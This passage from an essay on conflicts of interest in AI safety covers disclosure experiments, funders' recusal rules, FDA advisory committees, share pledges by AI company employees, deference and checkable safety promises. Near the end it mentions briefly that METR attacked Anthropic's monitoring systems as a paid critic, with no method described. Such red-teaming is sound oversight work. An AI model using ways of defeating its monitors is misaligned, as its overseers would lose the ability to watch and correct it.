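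The speaker's interest makes a difference of 21 percentage points before the check and only 5 afterwards. The table also shows that a conflicted speaker can still be informative. The employee's endorsement moves the listener by 4 points, but a rejection moves the listener by 30 because it goes against the employee's interest. A listener who discounts an endorsement because "they would say that" should fall back towards 50%, not below it, unless the speaker endorses unsound policies more often than sound ones.

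These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured such rates for anyone in AI safety. A listener also has to know which statements serve the speaker. Anthropic's warnings deserve the discount if Sacks is right that fear of AI helps the company, and its reassurances deserve it if Samin is right that the company plays down its own risks.

Karnofsky's defence of the new policy includes some claims that readers can check and others that they can't. Anyone can compare the old and new texts line by line, so his marriage hardly matters to his claims about what changed. Laing's discount does apply to his judgment that the new policy will make the world safer, because that depends on how competitors and governments will behave, which nobody can check yet.

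### Disclosure

Disclosure should help listeners make this adjustment. It takes little effort and is already common. Open Philanthropy listed its staff's ties to OpenAI on the 2017 grant page. Transformer disclosed in its article on Anthropic's future donors that Longview Philanthropy and Jeff Kaufman, whom it discussed, had both donated to its publisher.

Experiments suggest that disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had students guess the value of the coins in a jar after seeing it for about ten seconds from three feet away. Each guesser got written advice from another student who had examined the jar closely. The researchers paid guessers for accuracy, but they paid some advisers when the guess was accurate and others when it was too high. They told only some guessers about the second arrangement, in large bold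 type under the advice. Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same title, gives the average results for six jars with an average value of $18.16.

| | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers with an undisclosed conflict of interest gave estimates $3.32 higher than they privately believed, compared with $7.10 higher when the conflict was disclosed. Guessers who were told of the conflict moved about $2.50 further from the advice, but the advice had gone up by $4. Their average guess was almost exactly right only because guesses that were far too high cancelled out others that were far too low.

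In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined two reasons advisers may exaggerate after disclosing a conflict of interest. Advisers may expect listeners to discount what they say, and they may feel less guilty about misleading someone they have warned. An AI company employee who opens a post with "I own shares, so be sceptical" might then feel freer to make the company's case.

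Most students in the coin experiment undervalued the coins, so some inflated advice happened to be closer to the truth. To address this weakness, Cain and his colleagues ran another experiment with house prices, in which people had better information and stayed in the same pairs for four rounds. Disclosure had similar effects on what each side earned. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* also concludes that disclosure can make matters worse when advisers have reputations to protect, and that it may be unnecessary when they compete for clients.

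Some other experiments found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments made it unrealistically easy to tell when an adviser was lying. In one, advisers knew the narrow range in which the answer lay, so anyone who went outside it had plainly lied, and the listener soon found out. Most doctors with a conflict are not lying, because when the best treatment is uncertain, they can sincerely conclude that it is the one they profit from. Cain and Banker declare no conflicts of interest in the article, although Cain was defending his own earlier results. Still, AI safety is more like the situation they describe than like the favourable experiments, since a bad forecast about superintelligence may not be exposed for decades.

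Readers may also ignore a disclosure. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial in which a medical journal randomly chose whether to show authors' declarations to each of 838 reviewers, who assessed 1,480 manuscripts. The declarations did not affect the reviewers' recommendations, probably because the reviewers had no clear guidance on how to use them, according to UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don't Affect Peer Review* (2019). Readers of Transformer have no guidance either. They might do best to check whether an article is easier on Transformer's donors than on similar organisations.

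Disclosure works better when advisers can still refuse the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) asked volunteers to advise other people on the number of filled dots in a grid. Advisers could choose to earn $5 if the other person's estimate was accurate, or $10 if it was at least 100 too high. When their choice would stay secret, 63% chose the $10 deal. When they knew the other person would find out, only 33% did, and the share of accurate estimates rose from 14% to 35%. In a further experiment with 248 university alumni, the share choosing the conflicted deal fell from 39% to 16% with disclosure, and to 23% when advisers could decide whether to disclose but listeners learned of any refusal.

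The timing of a disclosure rule therefore matters. A researcher who knows in advance that every paper will mention her Anthropic shares can decline them, and a grantmaker can decline a seat on a company's board. Other conflicts, such as Karnofsky's marriage, can't reasonably be avoided. The volunteers also had only a few dollars at stake, and a rule that persuades people to give up $5 might not persuade them to give up enough money to buy a house.

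Disclosure becomes safetywashing, in the wide sense, when an organisation presents a list of its conflicts as if it had dealt with them. Cain and Banker think this may be the most consequential drawback of disclosure, because people who rely on it may stop trying to reduce the conflicts.

### Conflict policies and recusal

Recusal means that a person with a conflict of interest withdraws from the decision. It is intended to prevent favouritism in grants and hiring, whereas disclosure only alerts people to it.

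Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires everyone who investigates grants to keep a list, updated at least once a year, of financial interests and relationships that could matter, including relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors. The legal team then recommends a response, such as having the investigator tell the people who approve the grant, bringing in an independent reviewer, or asking the investigator to withdraw. The choice depends partly on whether a suitable substitute is available. Coefficient Giving also prohibits staff from trading shares of companies on a restricted list and generally discourages them from joining grantees' boards.

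Coefficient Giving's conflict-of-interest policy covers its team, so it applies to a grantmaker's friendship with someone at Anthropic but not to the Anthropic shares held by Moskovitz's foundation. The public summary also contains no promise to publish the conflicts behind individual grants.

Some other funders have stricter rules. Hewlett Foundation's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2020) bars directors, advisers and staff from any decision in which they have a conflict. The now-closed Atlantic Philanthropies required recusal and committed to publishing the conflicts behind approved grants. The Long-Term Future Fund, an EA fund that supports work on existential risk, instead drafted a policy, *Request for Feedback*, in which its managers wanted few recusals and tried to compensate by being very open about their conflicts.

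| Funder | What a conflicted person does | Who learns of the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Hewlett Foundation | Takes no part in the decision | The foundation, before it decides |
| Atlantic Philanthropies | Withdraws | Staff and board, then the public if the grant goes ahead |
| Coefficient Giving | Informs approvers, accepts an independent reviewer or withdraws, depending on the case | Managers, approvers and the legal team |
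| Long-Term Future Fund (draft) | Usually stays, but withdraws if the applicant is a current or recent partner | The public, when the fund recommends the grant |

Strict rules are harder to follow in a small field, where the person who best understands a project may well be a friend of whoever runs it. *COI policies for grantmakers*, written in 2023 as part of a project on reforming EA, suggests compromises. Grantmakers could treat a housemate or colleague as a moderate conflict and a close relative or current partner as a high one. They could withdraw without saying why, to protect their privacy. Funders could also publish their policies so that applicants can tell when grantmakers break them.

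Nobody has studied recusal in AI safety, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long had outside experts, many with ties to drug companies, vote on whether to approve drugs. The consumer group Public Citizen analysed 221 meetings between 2001 and 2004. According to the Pink Sheet, a trade publication, it found only a weak relationship between some kinds of conflict and voting, and concluded that excluding conflicted members would not have changed the outcomes. It still recommended recusal for large conflicts. Genevieve Pham-Kanter studied almost 16,000 votes over 15 years for The Milbank Quarterly and found signs of bias among experts with financial ties to only one company, but not among those with ties to several.

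Excluding people with conflicts of interest can leave a committee with less expertise. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019) reports that when an act of Congress effectively kept conflicted members off drug approval committees, the average member's expertise dropped sharply. Support for approval rose, the opposite of what people worried about drug companies' influence would have wanted.

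The evidence is clearer for members of the public who speak at these meetings. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, reviewed 18 studies and found mixed results for voting members. But speakers with financial ties had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of supporting the product. If half of the speakers without ties supported it, between 75% and 86% of those with ties would. Selection probably explains some of this difference, since companies have reason to sponsor people who already like their drugs. Someone who defends Anthropic on a forum is more like one of these speakers than like a committee member, and no conflict policy requires anyone to withdraw from a forum.

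A conflict-of-interest policy that outsiders cannot check could also become safetywashing. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, recommended that the FDA publish how it determines whether its advisers have conflicts of interest, and the health department agreed. Coefficient Giving could go further by publishing annual figures, such as how many grants involved a conflict, how many of those went to an independent reviewer, and how often the reviewer disagreed with the original investigator. If reviewers never disagreed, outsiders would have reason to ask whether the reviews had any effect.

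### Firewalls, refused money and outside funders

A firewall, such as Tarbell's rule on donors, separates funders from the people who do the work. It can prevent direct instructions, but not the unintended chilling effect that Moskovitz acknowledged, because grantees still know where their money comes from. Multi-year grants that the donor cannot cancel would do more to reduce grantees' fear of offending the donor, but the donor would have to keep paying for some bad work.

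Moskovitz's foundation could reduce its conflict of interest by putting its Anthropic stake in a blind trust, whose trustee could sell it without telling anyone. But everyone involved would know what had gone into the trust, so their interest in Anthropic's success would fade only as they came to believe that the trustee had sold the stake.

Some organisations, such as METR, refuse money from AI companies, while Apollo argues that evaluators should charge them a fair price. Anthropic's 2026 scaling policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, according to Transformer. A nonprofit that depended on gifts from Anthropic's employees might meet that requirement because it would own no shares, even though its income would rise and fall with the share price.

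Pham-Kanter's results suggest another arrangement, in which an evaluator works for several competing companies without depending on any one of them. This could help when the question is whether one company's model is safer than another's. But the companies may share an interest on other questions, such as whether the law should force all of them to slow down, and there an evaluator with five clients could be as biased as one with a single client.

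Donors from outside the movement, including governments, would make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna and on Anthropic's newly rich staff. But a government that wanted to beat China in AI might be no happier than an investor to read that its companies should pause. Public money also doesn't remove conflicts among experts. Studies in Gentilini and colleagues' review found voting members with conflicts of interest at between 15% and more than 70% of FDA advisory committee meetings.

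### Giving up shares, or promising to

Employees can reduce or remove the conflict of interest that company shares create by refusing the shares, selling them or pledging them to charity. Suppose an Anthropic employee owns $10 million in shares and has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release, and a delay would reduce the share price by 20%. The delay would cost the employee $2 million, or $1 million if they had pledged half of the shares, and nothing if they owned none.

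But a pledge can increase the total amount of money that depends on the company. According to one employee, Anthropic matches early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their shares. The $5 million pledge would bring in another $15 million, so charities would expect $20 million. If the matching gift also follows the share price, the delay would cost the employee $1 million and the charities $4 million. The pledge halves the employee's selfish reason to release the model, but it adds a charitable reason that a conscientious person may find harder to resist.

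The same employee argued that giving up their own shares would change little, because colleagues with similar values plan to give away far more. Anyone who cares about those causes already has a charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed. This is a fair point about the employee's own motives, but it means the company's culture of giving could bias even people who own no shares.

The founders' 80% pledge leaves them with large personal stakes. At the closing price on the first day of trading, each founder would keep about $4.6 billion, so a 1% fall in the share price would cost each about $46 million. The pledge limits what they can spend on themselves, but it doesn't make them neutral about the company. Citing it as proof of their neutrality would be safetywashing, at least in the wide sense.

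Refusing shares also has drawbacks. If only safety staff had to give them up, and got nothing in return, fewer good researchers would want those jobs. A company could pay safety staff the same total in cash, but they would still depend on it for their salary. Outsiders would probably find a researcher without shares more credible, while colleagues might listen more closely to one who owns shares and argues for something that will cost them all money. No study has compared the safety judgments of employees with and without shares.

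Other proposals concern the attraction of wealth and status more generally. Rowe suggested separating kinds of power so that wealth doesn't automatically bring cultural influence in the movement, but admitted that this would be hard to do from the bottom up. Marcus Abramovitch, another participant in the discussion, wanted AI safety groups to stop spending money just because they had it and to show commitment in ways that are hard to fake. West said that if Anthropic asked him how to keep people from regretting their time there, he would focus on giving them somewhere to go once they realised that a colleague was corrupt. Ending Anthropic's secret non-disparagement agreements, which people in that position used to face, was a step in this direction.

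### Showing where a belief came from

Deference can distort a debate even when no money is involved. The simplest remedy is for people to state the view they reach through their own reasoning separately from the view they hold after listening to others.

Suppose a respected leader puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 60%, and nine colleagues each privately put it at 10%. Out of respect, each colleague moves halfway towards the leader and says 35%. The private views average 15% and the stated views average 37.5%, which gives the leader's opinion the weight of five and a half people in the stated average. The leader may deserve that much weight, but listeners should be able to decide this for themselves. To do so, they need the colleagues to describe both their private and adjusted views, as Luke Muehlhauser did.

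The practice takes little time, but people may find it embarrassing to admit that they have no view of their own. Journalists may also quote only the more frightening number. Naming the people one defers to is easier and gives listeners much of the same benefit, since they can spot a shared source without estimating how correlated people's errors are.

Dated forecasts can show whether someone deserves deference. Forecasters can say, for example, whether a model will pass a certain test by next June or whether a company will spend $10 billion on one data centre. Questions about 2050 resolve too late to help. A single answer shows little, so the test requires many questions. Suppose one forecaster regularly gives 50% to events of a certain kind, and another gives 25%. If such events happen half the time, it takes about twenty independent questions, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour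 of the first forecaster. In practice it would take more, because events in AI often share a cause, such as a new generation of chips.

Forecasters can make their records misleading by choosing easy questions or announcing only their successes. To prevent this, somebody else could choose the questions and publish all the scores. Even then, a good record of predicting next year's benchmark results may be weak evidence that a forecaster can predict whether a superintelligent system would obey people.

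### Candour, promises and paid critics

Bensinger and others want people to say in public what they say in private. Abramovitch made a similar request of AI safety funders and organisations. He thought more and more of the work happens in private documents and chat channels, with an occasional post clearly written for public consumption. Michael Townsend, who began his career at Giving What We Can and now works in AI, sympathised but wondered how to weigh openness against making a valuable grant with sensitive details. Secrecy can protect a whistleblower or a security project's plans, and a policy adviser who says everything publicly may stop getting meetings.

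Outsiders can rarely tell whether people say the same things in private as in public, because they see only the public statements. They find out when private messages leak or come out in a lawsuit, as MacAskill's texts to Musk did. A funder could make this easier to check by publishing the memos behind its large decisions a year or two later, with personal details removed. Candour can also become safetywashing if a chief executive earns a reputation for honesty by warning of catastrophe while the company changes nothing.

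Written promises are easier to check than remembered conversations, as the disputes over Anthropic's scaling policy and Amodei's remarks to investors show. A promise that outsiders can judge needs a measurable trigger, a definite consequence, someone other than the company to decide whether the trigger has occurred, and a rule about changing it. "We will pause if the risks become unacceptable" has none of these. A better version might read as follows:

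> If an outside evaluator finds that the model completes more than half of the tasks on this published list, we will not release it until the same evaluator confirms that the safeguards work. We will announce any change to this promise 90 days before it takes effect.

This kind of promise can become badly outdated, as Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge did, and a company bound to a bad test might delay a harmless product for months. The notice period lets the company change its mind, but publicly and while customers, staff and regulators can still object. Dropping such a promise openly breaks less trust than editing it quietly, though people who took jobs because of the promise still lose what they relied on.

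Organisations can also pay people to attack their conclusions, much as METR attacked Anthropic's monitoring systems. Reviewers could similarly look for the strongest case against a funder's strategy or a forecast. As a cheaper option for individuals, Abramovitch suggested that people with power rely on a clever friend who knew them before they had it, has no incentive to agree with them, and has the job of telling them when they are going wrong.

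The person under review should not choose the reviewer, because they may keep hiring lenient ones, and a reviewer who hopes for more work has a reason to be gentle. An organisation could therefore pay the whole fee in advance, let a third party pick the critic, and agree that the critic will publish whatever they find. The peer review trial suggests that reviewers also need clear instructions, including what to do about the author's interests. A review that nobody acts on is no better than an X-Risk Sheet filled in as a formality, so the organisation should publish its reply next to the criticism and say which decisions it changed as a result.
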